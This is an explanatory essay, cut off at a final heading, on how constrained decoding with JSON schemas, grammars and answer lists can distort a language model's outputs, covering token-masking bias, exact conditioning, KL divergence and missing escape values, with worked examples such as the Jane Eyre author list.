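# Does forcing language models to satisfy output constraints make them less truthful?

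## What constrained decoding is and what "less truthful" can mean

Constrained decoding is a way of running a language model so that all its output satisfies a rule fixed in advance, such as a JSON schema, the grammar of a programming language, or a list of permitted answers. (JSON is a plain-text data format made of named fields and their values, and a schema defines which fields must appear and what kind of value each may hold.) The software that runs the model enforces the rule by removing, at each step, any option that would break it. Engineers also call this "structured" or "guided" decoding, and a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, treats all three names as interchangeable. The purpose is to let other programs read the output without errors. The output may still be false, though, and the constraint may have contributed to that.

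### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3, 151,000 for the Qwen models and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

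Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" as the start of a reply, then 0.5 to a full stop, then 0.9 to ending the text there. The reply "Yes." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model in this way, as a distribution over all possible strings, built up from left to right.

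A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. Sampling picks at random in proportion to each token's probability, so the reply above turns up about 27 times in a hundred. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates how the same model can continue the prompt "Once upon a time" differently under each method. Greedy decoding produces "there was a young girl who lived in a small village", while sampling from the top tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability produces "the rivers ran backwards and the fish learned to fly".

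Choosing the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 but can lead to many different endings, each with probability at most 0.3, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to a single ending with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token, so the finished text has probability at most 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3), although the best text starting with the second token has probability 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9). Choosing tokens without looking ahead causes a similar problem when the output must satisfy a constraint.

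### A mask at work

The usual way to enforce a rule is token masking. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains it with about the smallest schema that is still useful:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "value": { "type": "number" } },
  "required": ["value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The output must be only an object with one field, `value`, which holds a number. Suppose a user pastes in meeting notes and asks how many people came. Without the constraint, the model might well begin with "The" or "According", but the mask blocks those tokens.

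| Text so far | Examples of allowed tokens | Examples of removed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | `{` and `{"` | `The`, `According`, `42` |
| `{"val` | `ue` | `{`, `id` |

The finished output might be `{"value": 42}`.

At each step, the software checks which tokens could come next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, rescales the model's remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to choose the next token. Li and colleagues describe this as the general pattern. A token passes the check if at least one valid text begins with everything written so far plus that token. To run the check, the software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates all the valid texts and no others. OpenAI uses context-free grammars. Some other tools use simpler finite-state machines, which track only which of a fixed number of states they are in and cannot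 in general match brackets nested to any depth.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that masking works with both sampling and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Confusingly, some papers call token masking itself "greedy", even when the next token is sampled randomly from those the mask allows.

The mask doesn't change how the network computes probabilities, but each token it forces becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next ones. A constraint on punctuation at the start of an answer can therefore, in principle, change the content that follows.

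### Where developers use it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that structured output has become the default interface between language models and other software. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, covers data extraction, classification and responses that feed straight into another program. In its first example, John Smith writes an email asking about the Enterprise plan and requesting a demonstration. The model fills in the four fields the schema requires: name, email address, plan of interest, and whether Smith asked for a demonstration. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* applies the same method to function calls, in which the model asks a program to do something. To search for flights, for example, the model has to supply a destination and a date in the form the program expects.

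Anthropic warns that without enforcing the output format, a model can produce malformed JSON, leave out a required field or put text where a number belongs, and any of these errors can break the application that receives the output. Before the large vendors built in enforcement, developers used open-source tools, wrote careful prompts and repeated requests until they got valid output.

Code is also a natural case, since every programming language already has a grammar. A mask is also useful when the list of permitted answers is too long for a prompt. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* describes a task in which the model must express the facts in a passage using only names from Wikidata, a public database with 2.7 million entity names in the version used. A mask can enforce that list, which a few worked examples in a prompt cannot convey.

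Vendors guarantee only the form of the output. OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed mistakes inside the values among the feature's limitations. Its current guide, *Structured Outputs*, adds that the model always tries to follow the schema, "which can result in hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated". "Hallucination" is the field's loose term for fluent statements that are false or made up. OpenAI gives no measurements with this warning, but it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

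According to the same guide, every field must be present, but the developer can allow a field to hold `null`, JSON's explicit empty value. An escape value is a permitted entry, such as this one, that lets the model decline to answer without breaking the format. OpenAI and Anthropic both let safety refusals override the schema, but a model that merely lacks evidence can decline only if the developer has provided an escape value.

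### Four things "less truthful" can mean

In the John Smith email example, suppose the developer adds a required field for Smith's country, whose value must come from a fixed list of country names. The email does not mention a country.

The simplest kind of untruth is a loss of correctness, where the model gives a wrong answer, such as "Basic" when the plan named in the email is Enterprise. Researchers measure this loss by giving a model the same questions with and without the required format and comparing the scores. Lee and colleagues define their "format tax" as performance in free text minus performance in the required format.

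Now suppose the model writes "United States" for the country. Its source does not support that claim, even if Smith does live in Ohio. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally separate the two failures. Under their faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if the reference text gives insufficient evidence for any claim in it. Under their factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue. The criteria give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They give different results for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, such as "United States" when Smith does live in Ohio. Valjakka and colleagues favor factual correctness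 for general-knowledge questions and accept faithfulness as the usual target for summaries and other work from a given document. Filling in a form from an email belongs with the latter. Below, "fabrication" means stating a specific value for which the input gives no evidence.

A third possibility involves comparing the model with itself. Ask it in prose where Smith lives, and it may well reply that the email does not say. If the same model, given the same email, fills the country field with "United States", it has asserted something in the form that it would decline to assert in free text. It is tempting to call this dishonesty, but the standard definitions fit badly:

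- *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines truthfulness as saying what is true and honesty as saying what one believes, so that an honest answer is the value the agent thinks most probable. A model that considers the United States the likeliest country passes this test by writing it down.
- Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and aims to make someone accept it. They establish the belief by putting the question neutrally several times and checking that the answers agree. Where a model shows no stable belief, they do not count its statement as a lie.

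Either way, the model is excused, but someone reading the database finds a flat assertion where a reader of prose would have found an admission of ignorance. Researchers also often cannot tell what a model takes to be true, in which case honesty is "operationally undefined", as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts it. Comparing a form with free text avoids this problem because it needs only the two outputs. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) does this by keeping the input and question fixed while changing the answer format. One input is a social-media post that shows a count of 870 replies but none of their text. The comparison misses models that also make things up in prose, because their answers show no change.

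Finally, calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90 percent confidence, about ninety of them should be right. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) treats calibration as part of honesty, together with holding back when unsure. But calibration can fail on its own, since confidence can rise while the share of right answers stays the same. The confidence may be a number in the model's output or one that software computes from the token probabilities. Anthropic's example schema for classifying customer feedback uses the first kind, with a `confidence` field next to the category. Masking directly changes the second kind. If the permitted country names had 2.5 percent of the probability in total before the mask, and "United States" had 2 percent, rescaling raises "United States" to 80 percent.

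Most studies measure only correctness. The earlier work reviewed in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) mostly tests reasoning and answer accuracy under different formats. According to Usman, studies of format use questions that have answers, and benchmarks for structured output score fields that have answers, while benchmarks for abstention, which test whether a model will say that it does not know, let it reply in prose and never vary the format. Usman is introducing a benchmark to fill this gap and so has an interest in making it look wide, but others describe the field in much the same way. *Padding to k* (2026) observes that JSONSchemaBench, a collection of 10,000 real-world schemas, tests whether the decoder meets the schema, but not what the model puts into the slots that the schema forces it to fill. Ren and colleagues argue that many benchmarks labeled as tests of honesty really measure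 accuracy. A constraint could therefore leave accuracy scores unchanged and still lead a model to invent values for fields that have no answer.

### Three possible causes

If constrained outputs do turn out less truthful in one of these senses, the constraint could have done the damage in three ways.

1. Sampler bias: masking checks only whether a text is valid so far, as Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, put it, and takes no account of how likely the model is to finish it validly, so it can favour valid answers that the model itself considers improbable.
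2. Exclusion: the rule may leave no room for the true or honest answer, as a list of countries without "not stated" does, and then no method of sampling can produce it.
3. The request for a format: a prompt that asks for JSON is a different prompt, and the model may answer it differently before the decoder has removed a single token.

In ordinary use, the requested format, which the prompt asks for, and the enforced format, which the decoder imposes, change together. When a developer turns on structured outputs, for example, Anthropic's service automatically adds an instruction explaining the expected format. Its SDKs also move some rules that the decoder cannot enforce, such as a minimum value for a number, into the field's description, where they are only requests. If the answers then get worse, the developer cannot tell whether the request or the enforcement is responsible. Lee and colleagues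 separate the two by keeping the prompt fixed and turning only the mask on and off.

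## How token masking favours unlikely answers

A mask checks only that some valid text begins with what has been written so far, so the model can start on text whose likely ending is forbidden and then have to finish it with an ending to which it assigns very low probability. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, where a model continued the words "The Fed says" under the rule that no word may have more than five letters. One masked continuation reads "US infl- ation is back". The mask allowed the letters "infl" because they break no rule, and blocked the rest of the word only after the model had written them.

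A year later, Park and colleagues were the first to state the problem formally. They aim for exact conditioning, in which each valid output appears in proportion to its probability under the unconstrained model. Masking produces a different distribution, which can be derived with a little algebra.

### The probability of a masked output

Write p(x) for the probability that the unconstrained model gives to a complete output x, including the token that ends it. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the total probability of the allowed tokens at a given step the feasible mass. If it is α₁ at the first step, α₂ at the second and so on, rescaling divides the first token's probability by α₁, the second token's by α₂, and so on to the end. The probability of x under masking is therefore

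$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha_1 \times \alpha_2 \times \cdots \times \alpha_n}$$

Exact conditioning divides by a single number instead. That number is the valid mass Z, the total probability of all valid outputs:

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

Z is the same for every valid output, so exact conditioning leaves their relative odds alone. If the model considers one valid answer forty times as likely as another, it stays forty times as likely. The feasible masses, however, depend on the path. For two valid outputs x and y, masking gives

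$$\frac{q(x)}{q(y)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(y)} \times \frac{\text{product of feasible masses along } y}{\text{product of feasible masses along } x}$$

Masking preserves the odds between two answers only if their products of feasible masses are equal. If the mask removes tokens holding nearly all of the model's probability at some step on the path to x, the product for x is tiny and x comes out far too often. The ratio of q(x) to the exact probability of x is Z divided by the product of the feasible masses for x.

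### Five binary digits

Özgü and colleagues work through a small example adapted from Park and colleagues. The grammar accepts the string 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, so 17 strings are valid. At each of five steps, the model writes 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Every string therefore has probability 1/32, so Z is 17/32 and exact conditioning gives each valid string a probability of 1/17.

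| Output | Feasible mass at each step | Product | Probability under masking | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

Both digits can start a valid string, so the mask changes nothing at the first step and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the only valid string is 00000, so the mask forces the other four zeros. As a result, 00000 appears 8.5 times as often as it should, while each of the other sixteen valid strings appears about half as often as it should.

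Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give an example in which a model picks each of three digits as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a valid string contains exactly one 1. The three valid strings should each have a probability of 1/3, but masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2, and 001 and 010 a probability of 1/4 each. With a model like this, masking favours the opening with the fewest valid endings. As far as they know, the widely used tools and OpenAI's own service all decode by masking.

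Park and colleagues tried the five-digit grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a constraint, the model followed the prompt about 90 percent of the time. With the mask on, only 30 percent of its strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and whenever it started with 0, the mask allowed only 00000, which satisfies the grammar but doesn't end in 1. Exact conditioning would almost never produce that string, because the model assigns it a very small probability.

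### Who wrote *Jane Eyre*?

The same arithmetic can change a fact. Suppose a program asks a model who wrote *Jane Eyre* and accepts only names from a list. The model has muddled the Brontë sisters, and the list happens not to include Emily. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Unconstrained model | On the list? | Exact conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Brontë | 0.55 | No | 0 | 0 |
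| Charlotte Brontë (correct) | 0.44 | Yes | 0.978 | 0.44 |
| Emily Dickinson | 0.01 | Yes | 0.022 | 0.56 |

Exact conditioning drops Emily Brontë and rescales what remains, so Charlotte gets 0.44/0.45.

If each first name and each surname is one token, the model starts with "Emily" with probability 0.56 (0.55 + 0.01), and the mask allows it because Emily Dickinson is on the list. The model then gives "Brontë" a probability of 0.982 (0.55/0.56) and "Dickinson" 0.018, but the mask removes "Brontë" and rescaling raises "Dickinson" to 1. The final answer is therefore "Emily Dickinson" with probability 0.56, even though the model considered her 44 times less likely than Charlotte Brontë. Always choosing the most likely token is even worse, because it picks "Emily" (0.56) over "Charlotte" (0.44) and so answers "Emily Dickinson" every time.

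*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case with nearly the same numbers. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The function for this was called `matrix_rank` in older versions and is called `linalg.matrix_rank` in version 2.0. The model gives the old name a probability of 57.44 percent and the new one 19.21 percent. It gives 0.20 percent to `matrix_power`, which exists in version 2.0 but raises a matrix to a power. With a mask that allows only existing functions, `matrix_power` rises to 57.70 percent and the right function to 20.12 percent. `matrix_power` rises so much because the mask has to allow its opening, "matrix", but then blocks "rank", which the model gives 99.59 percent at that point.

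Masking does at least leave the probability of Charlotte Brontë at 0.44. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never lowers the probability of a permitted answer, because it divides by feasible masses, which are never more than 1. If the correct answer is on the list, masking therefore produces it at least as often as the unconstrained model does. In the *Jane Eyre* example, masking only replaces one wrong answer with another, so a score that counts right answers would show no damage. The loss appears only in comparison with exact conditioning, which would have been right 98 percent of the time.

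The proof holds the prompt, the required format and any preceding reasoning fixed. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. For example, if the required format is a bare name, the unconstrained model's reply "It was Charlotte Brontë, in 1847" counts as wrong. The theorem therefore does not show that a masked model is right as often as the same model answering freely in prose.

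### Why confident models can fare worse

A coin flip is a mild case, because neither outcome is very unlikely. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when the model is nearly certain. In its example, the model writes two-letter strings of As and Bs, and AA is forbidden. If the model considers all four strings equally likely, each of the three allowed strings should have a probability of 1/3, but masking gives AB 1/2, which is 1.5 times too much. If the model instead starts with A half the time but then follows it with B with a probability of only 0.0001, masking still gives AB 1/2, because B is the only letter allowed after A. Exact conditioning would give AB a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so masking produces it about 5,000 times too often.

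Melcer and colleagues call this amplification, and point out that it is worse at low entropy, when the model puts almost all its probability on one continuation. This often happens partway through names and stock phrases. After "Emily" in an answer about the Brontës, for example, the surname is almost certain. The effect also compounds with length. If an output passes through two steps that each have a feasible mass of 0.0001, its probability is multiplied by 100 million.

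In one of their samples, Mistral-7B had to summarize the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. Without masking, the model broke the rule and named Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky. With masking, it still named Minsky, using Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and listed "Clrk Quincy Shrffngton" and "W. Ross Quilp" as pioneers. W. Ross Ashby was a real British pioneer of cybernetics, and the model was probably generating his name when the mask blocked the A. This is a single sample under a deliberately awkward rule, but "W. Ross Quilp" would pass for a real person's name in a database.

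### Future validity

To get the *Jane Eyre* answer right, the decoder needs one more number at the first token: the probability that the model, having written "Emily" and continuing freely, ends with a name on the list. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call this future validity. Park and colleagues' term is "expected future grammaticality". For "Emily" it is 0.018 and for "Charlotte" it is 1. Multiply each token's probability by its future validity and the result is 0.01 for "Emily" and 0.44 for "Charlotte", which rescale to 0.022 and 0.978. Doing this at every step gives exact conditioning:

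$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far, valid}) \propto p(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times \text{future validity}$$

Masking treats every allowed token as if it were certain to lead to a valid output. In the PyTorch example, correcting this would cut the probability of opening with "matrix" from 60.46 percent to 0.55 percent.

The mask doesn't contain the missing number. Suppose the list had contained Emily Brontë instead of Emily Dickinson. The mask and the model's probabilities at the first token would be the same, but the correct probability of "Emily" would be 0.556 instead of 0.022. A method that uses only the mask and the current token probabilities would give "Emily" the same probability for both lists, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

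Nie and colleagues prove a result of this kind for speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Engineers call the technique lossless because it reproduces its target distribution exactly. That target is normally the large model's own distribution, but with a mask it is the masked distribution, so no such decoder can sample from the exact distribution where the masked and exact distributions differ.

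They also measured the distance between the two, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For Qwen3-8B, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets. The bracket figure is extreme because the unconstrained model would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The JSON figures are a better guide to ordinary use, although most real schemas allow far more than 24 outputs.

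Computing future validity exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 16 billion two-token continuations. Programmers usually make such sums manageable by breaking them into parts and reusing the results. Park and colleagues explain that this works for the grammar but not for the model, because the model's probability for the last token depends on every token before it.

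The calculation would be hard even with a simpler model. Nie and colleagues show that it is #P-hard for context-free grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check. Their proof uses a model that always gives every symbol the same probability. The future validity of a first symbol is then the fraction of strings starting with that symbol that are valid. Computing it would let us count the valid strings of a given length, which is itself #P-complete.

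Software can avoid this problem when the list of allowed answers is short by scoring every entry, as in the *Jane Eyre* table. For larger formats, researchers either estimate future validity or correct for it afterwards. Lew and colleagues, for instance, weight each draft by its feasible masses, which cancels the division in the masking formula.

### Forced punctuation

Reddy and colleagues attribute much of the problem to formatting. A model that would naturally start with "The answer is" gives an opening brace very little probability, but a JSON mask forces it to write the brace anyway, followed by a quotation mark, a field name and a colon. In their example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, which is 14. When the mask required a reply with a single `answer` field, the model wrote 27. The feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gave to tokens the mask allowed,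 was close to zero for the early tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout. When the model first wrote a draft without the mask and then filled in the JSON, it answered 14 with near-total confidence.

Every valid output in this example opens with the same characters, including the brace, so the tiny feasible masses of that opening appear in every product in the masking formula and cancel. Exact conditioning would force the same opening, so sampler bias from the opening cannot explain why the result was 27 rather than 14. The forced text may still do harm, because the model computes its answer from a context that it would rarely have written itself, but a better sampler would not remove that harm. A more ordinary explanation is that 27 is the value of 2x − 1, a step on the way to the solution, and the form left no room to write the steps down.

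Format constraints do bias sampling when they affect the openings of different answers differently. Suppose a schema requires dates with the year first, and a user asks for the date of the Battle of Hastings. Without the mask, the model would probably write "14 October 1066". With the mask, it can still write "14", because a year can start with those digits. The mask then blocks "October", so the model has to continue with a date in the 1400s. Stating the date format in the prompt would make the model much less likely to start with the day.

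### Outputs that never end

Masking can also lead to an output that never finishes, in which case the guarantee of valid output doesn't apply. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps writing opening braces. Each one is allowed because enough closing braces could still follow, but generation stops at the length limit and the result is not valid JSON.

In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) describe this problem in scripts generated for a video game. Their mask enforced syntax, variable types and the list of available functions. The only failures were runs that exceeded the 1,500-token limit, typically because the model was repeating itself. They attribute the repetition to the same distortion, in which the model gets the constraint slightly wrong and the mask then blocks every natural continuation. They also cite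 reports of endless blank space in JSON output from several tools, including OpenAI's JSON mode, and say that such loops are more frequent with smaller models. The developers of Outlines, an open-source tool, responded by permitting only a single space, which does not stop other kinds of repetition.

Exact conditioning assigns probability only to finished outputs, so it cannot loop forever. A page of blank space is easier to notice than a wrong name in an author field.

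### When masking causes no distortion

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking matches exact conditioning at a given step if and only if every allowed token has the same future validity. Nie and colleagues arrive at the same condition. If it holds at every step, the whole output has the same distribution as under exact conditioning.

This is true when the model never strays from the format, since every feasible mass is then 1 and the mask has nothing to remove. It is also true at any step where only one token is allowed, such as in the fixed field names of a schema. It is nearly true for a choice among single-token answers. If a mask permits only the letters A to D followed by the end of the text, there is no distortion as long as the model is equally likely to stop after each letter. It may be less likely to stop after "A", which is also an English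 word. Some of the probability of "A" may belong to replies that start "A governess", and masking would add all of that to the probability of answer A.

Masking causes little error when the allowed tokens have similar future validity. Alpay and Senturk bound the error at a single step using the ratio between the highest and lowest future validity among those tokens. With a ratio of 1.02, masking can misplace at most about 10 percent of the probability at that step, and usually far less. In the *Jane Eyre* example the ratio is 56, which is too large for the bound to give any useful limit. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the gap was small for a permissive pattern, any run of a's followed by any run of b's, and large for nested brackets with a limit on depth and length.

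### Unlikely does not mean false

An output that the model considers unlikely can still be true. Suppose the question had been who wrote "Because I could not stop for Death", which is by Emily Dickinson, and a very inaccurate model had given the same three probabilities. Masking would have raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.56, while exact conditioning would have raised it only to 0.022. Sampler bias pulls the output away from the model's own probabilities, which makes it less truthful only where those probabilities favour true answers. On one of Park and colleagues' programming problems, plain masking produced correct programs more often than their bias-correcting sampler.

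## What exact conditioning preserves and what it cannot repair

The simplest way to condition exactly on a constraint is to run the unconstrained model until it produces a valid output and discard the invalid ones. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) shows that the outputs kept this way follow the exact conditional distribution. The valid mass Z is the share of runs that succeed, so the procedure needs 1/Z runs on average, as *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) points out. The procedure is often far too slow to use, but it shows that exact conditioning keeps the valid outputs as they were and loses whatever the invalid ones contained.

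### The odds between valid answers

Exact conditioning doesn't change the relative odds of the valid outputs. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that it doesn't distort the model's knowledge or reasoning within those outputs, and that no other distribution has this property.

Exact conditioning preserves the odds between particular strings of text, but one answer can have several wordings. Suppose a model must fill in a one-word field for where people first cultivated potatoes. In this invented example, it assigns a probability of 0.80 to "South America", 0.04 to "Africa" and 0.02 to "Peru", which is also acceptable. The rest goes to other replies that the field would reject. Without the constraint, the model is about 20 times as likely to produce one of the two good answers as "Africa". With it, "Africa" gets 2/3 of the probability and "Peru" gets 1/3. The odds between those two words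 are still 2 to 1, but the wrong answer is now twice as likely as the right one. Allowing two words in the field would help, but a better sampler would not.

### The smallest possible change

Any constraint that removes something the model might have written changes its distribution. Exact conditioning makes the smallest such change, if we measure change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a constrained distribution q and the unconstrained model p, this is

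$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of q's probability for the output to p's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

Exact conditioning makes every valid output 1/Z times as likely as before, so the average is simply log₂(1/Z), or −log₂ Z. For any other distribution q that produces only valid outputs, Kim and colleagues derive

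$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{valid}}) - \log_2 Z$$

where p_valid is the exact distribution. The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the exact distribution itself. Every method of enforcing the constraint therefore costs at least −log₂ Z, and only exact conditioning costs no more than that.

Token masking also makes the smallest possible change, but one token at a time. Reddy and colleagues prove that rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens gives the permitted next-token distribution closest to the model's own. Minimizing the change at each token does not necessarily minimize the total change, and the excess, KL(q ‖ p_valid), measures sampler bias. In the example from Dang and colleagues, where a valid string has three binary digits and exactly one 1, Z is 3/8 and the smallest possible divergence from the model is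 1.42 bits. Masking produces a divergence of 1.50 bits, of which sampler bias accounts for 0.08.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each output. Exact conditioning moves a probability of 1 − Z from the invalid outputs to the valid ones, so its distance from the unconstrained model is 1 − Z. Masking has the same distance because it also removes all probability from the invalid outputs and never lowers the probability of a valid one. Total variation distance measures how much probability the constraint moved but not where it went, so it cannot detect sampler bias.

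### When the schema leaves out the honest answer

Suppose a shop uses a model to label the sentiment of customer reviews, and the schema allows only "positive" or "negative." One review reads only "Arrived on Tuesday." Without this constraint, the model gives "cannot tell" a probability of 0.90, "positive" 0.06 and "negative" 0.04.

Z is 0.10, so exact conditioning returns "positive" with probability 0.60 and "negative" with probability 0.40. The constrained model always returns a label, even though the unconstrained model returns one only a tenth of the time. Running the unconstrained model until it produces a valid label would take ten attempts on average. The discarded replies would all state that the review doesn't settle the matter, but the database would store only the label.

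No sampler can avoid unsupported claims here, because its probabilities for "positive" and "negative" must add up to 1. It can only change how often each claim appears. Always picking the likelier label would mark every such review "positive". If each label is a single token and the model always stops after it, masking gives the same probabilities as exact conditioning, 0.60 and 0.40, so there is no sampler bias to correct.

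The KL divergence separates the part of the change that a better sampler could remove from the part that comes with the constraint:

| Example | Valid mass Z | Smallest possible change | Added by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits with exactly one 1 | 0.375 | 1.42 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Author of *Jane Eyre*, from a list | 0.45 | 1.15 bits | 2.10 bits |
| Sentiment of the review | 0.10 | 3.32 bits | 0 |

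In the *Jane Eyre* case, the right answer was on the list, and exact conditioning recovered it. In the review case, the loss occurs entirely because the schema excludes "cannot tell", so the remedy is to add it as a third permitted value. Z is then 1, and the constraint has no effect.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studies the same problem in software that picks which tool a model should call. Unlike a format rule, which restricts how the model may write an answer, a list of tool names restricts which answers it can give. If the list has no entry for calling no tool, Lee writes, declining is "physically impossible". The strictest forms in Usman's fabrication test also leave models no way to decline, because they have required fields and no escape value.

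A low valid mass doesn't prove that the constraint has excluded honest answers. Another model might give 0.90 to "The review is positive", which the schema also forbids because it is a full sentence. Z would again be 0.10 and the smallest possible change 3.32 bits, but the constraint would have removed only a wording. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that in many structured domains fewer than 1 percent of unconstrained outputs are valid. That puts the total variation distance above 0.99, even where the discarded text gave the same answers in a different layout. Someone has to read what the mask removes to find out whether honest answers are being lost.

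The 60–40 split is also fragile because dividing by a small Z magnifies any error in the model's probabilities. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025), a learning theory paper, shows that if two distributions are a total variation distance d apart, conditioning both on an event with probability Z under the first leaves them at most 2d/Z apart. With Z at 0.10, an error of 0.02 could grow to as much as 0.40. In the review example, moving 0.02 of probability from "positive" to "negative" would reverse the split to 40–60.

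### A guarantee for the correct answer

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed prompt and fixed earlier reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of a permitted answer. If the correct answer is permitted, its probability rises when the mask removes, at any step on the way to it, a token to which the model gave some probability. When the constraint also applies to the reasoning, it may block good arguments along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues call the effect on correctness indeterminate in general.

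The theorem also assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues think this usually holds, because a schema can fix the layout and leave the answer field open to any text. One exception is when a model puts valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the markup that chatbots use to display code. Many programs accept such replies, but Nguyen and colleagues count them as failures. They explain that an evaluator who counts them as correct must also let the schema permit the fence, or the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

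Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem is weaker than it looks, because it covers every permitted answer, true or false. If 001 is the right answer in the three-digit example, masking raises its probability from 1/8 to 1/4, but raises that of the wrong answer 100 from 1/8 to 1/2. The total probability of a valid but wrong answer rises from 1/4 to 3/4. Accuracy would double, but someone who relies on every valid output would receive three times as many false ones. Without the mask, most runs ended in an invalid string, which a program could at least reject.

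A wrong answer can also overtake the right one, as "Emily Dickinson" did, which matters if a developer samples many outputs and keeps the most common. The right answer may also gain less probability than it would under exact conditioning, which would raise 001 to 1/3. In the five-digit example from Özgü and colleagues, a right answer that starts with 1 gains nothing from masking, because the mask removes no competing tokens at any step along its path.

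In the review example, declining is the correct answer, but the constraint forbids it, so the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.90 to zero. Nguyen and colleagues call this case "total exclusion" and agree that the constraint then strictly hurts whenever the unconstrained model had any chance of being right. They test the theorem mainly on mathematics and letter puzzles that all have answers, so declining is never correct there.

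Adding an escape value does not always restore the guarantee. Lee gave small models 200 requests that none of the ten available tools could handle. The prompt told the models to answer "None" when no tool fit, and the mask allowed "None" along with the ten tool names. With English requests and replies limited to one line, Qwen3-0.6B correctly declined 59.0 percent of the time without the mask and 35.5 percent with it. With the same requests in Korean, the mask raised the rate from 44.0 to 63.5 percent.

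The English result probably doesn't contradict the theorem, even though the prompt was identical and the right answer was permitted. The likely explanation is again that one answer has many wordings. The theorem covers only one exact string, and a model may word most of its refusals differently. Lee ran the models at temperature 0, which means always choosing the most likely token, so a mask can't change a reply that already starts with the permitted text "None". The most likely token remains the most likely after others are removed. The lost refusals must therefore have started in some other way. Lee's scoring accepts any reply that contains "None" before any tool name, so a sentence such as "The right choice is None" counts as correct without the mask. The mask blocks "The", and the most likely permitted opening may then be the name of a tool.

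### Is a constraint like a discovered fact?

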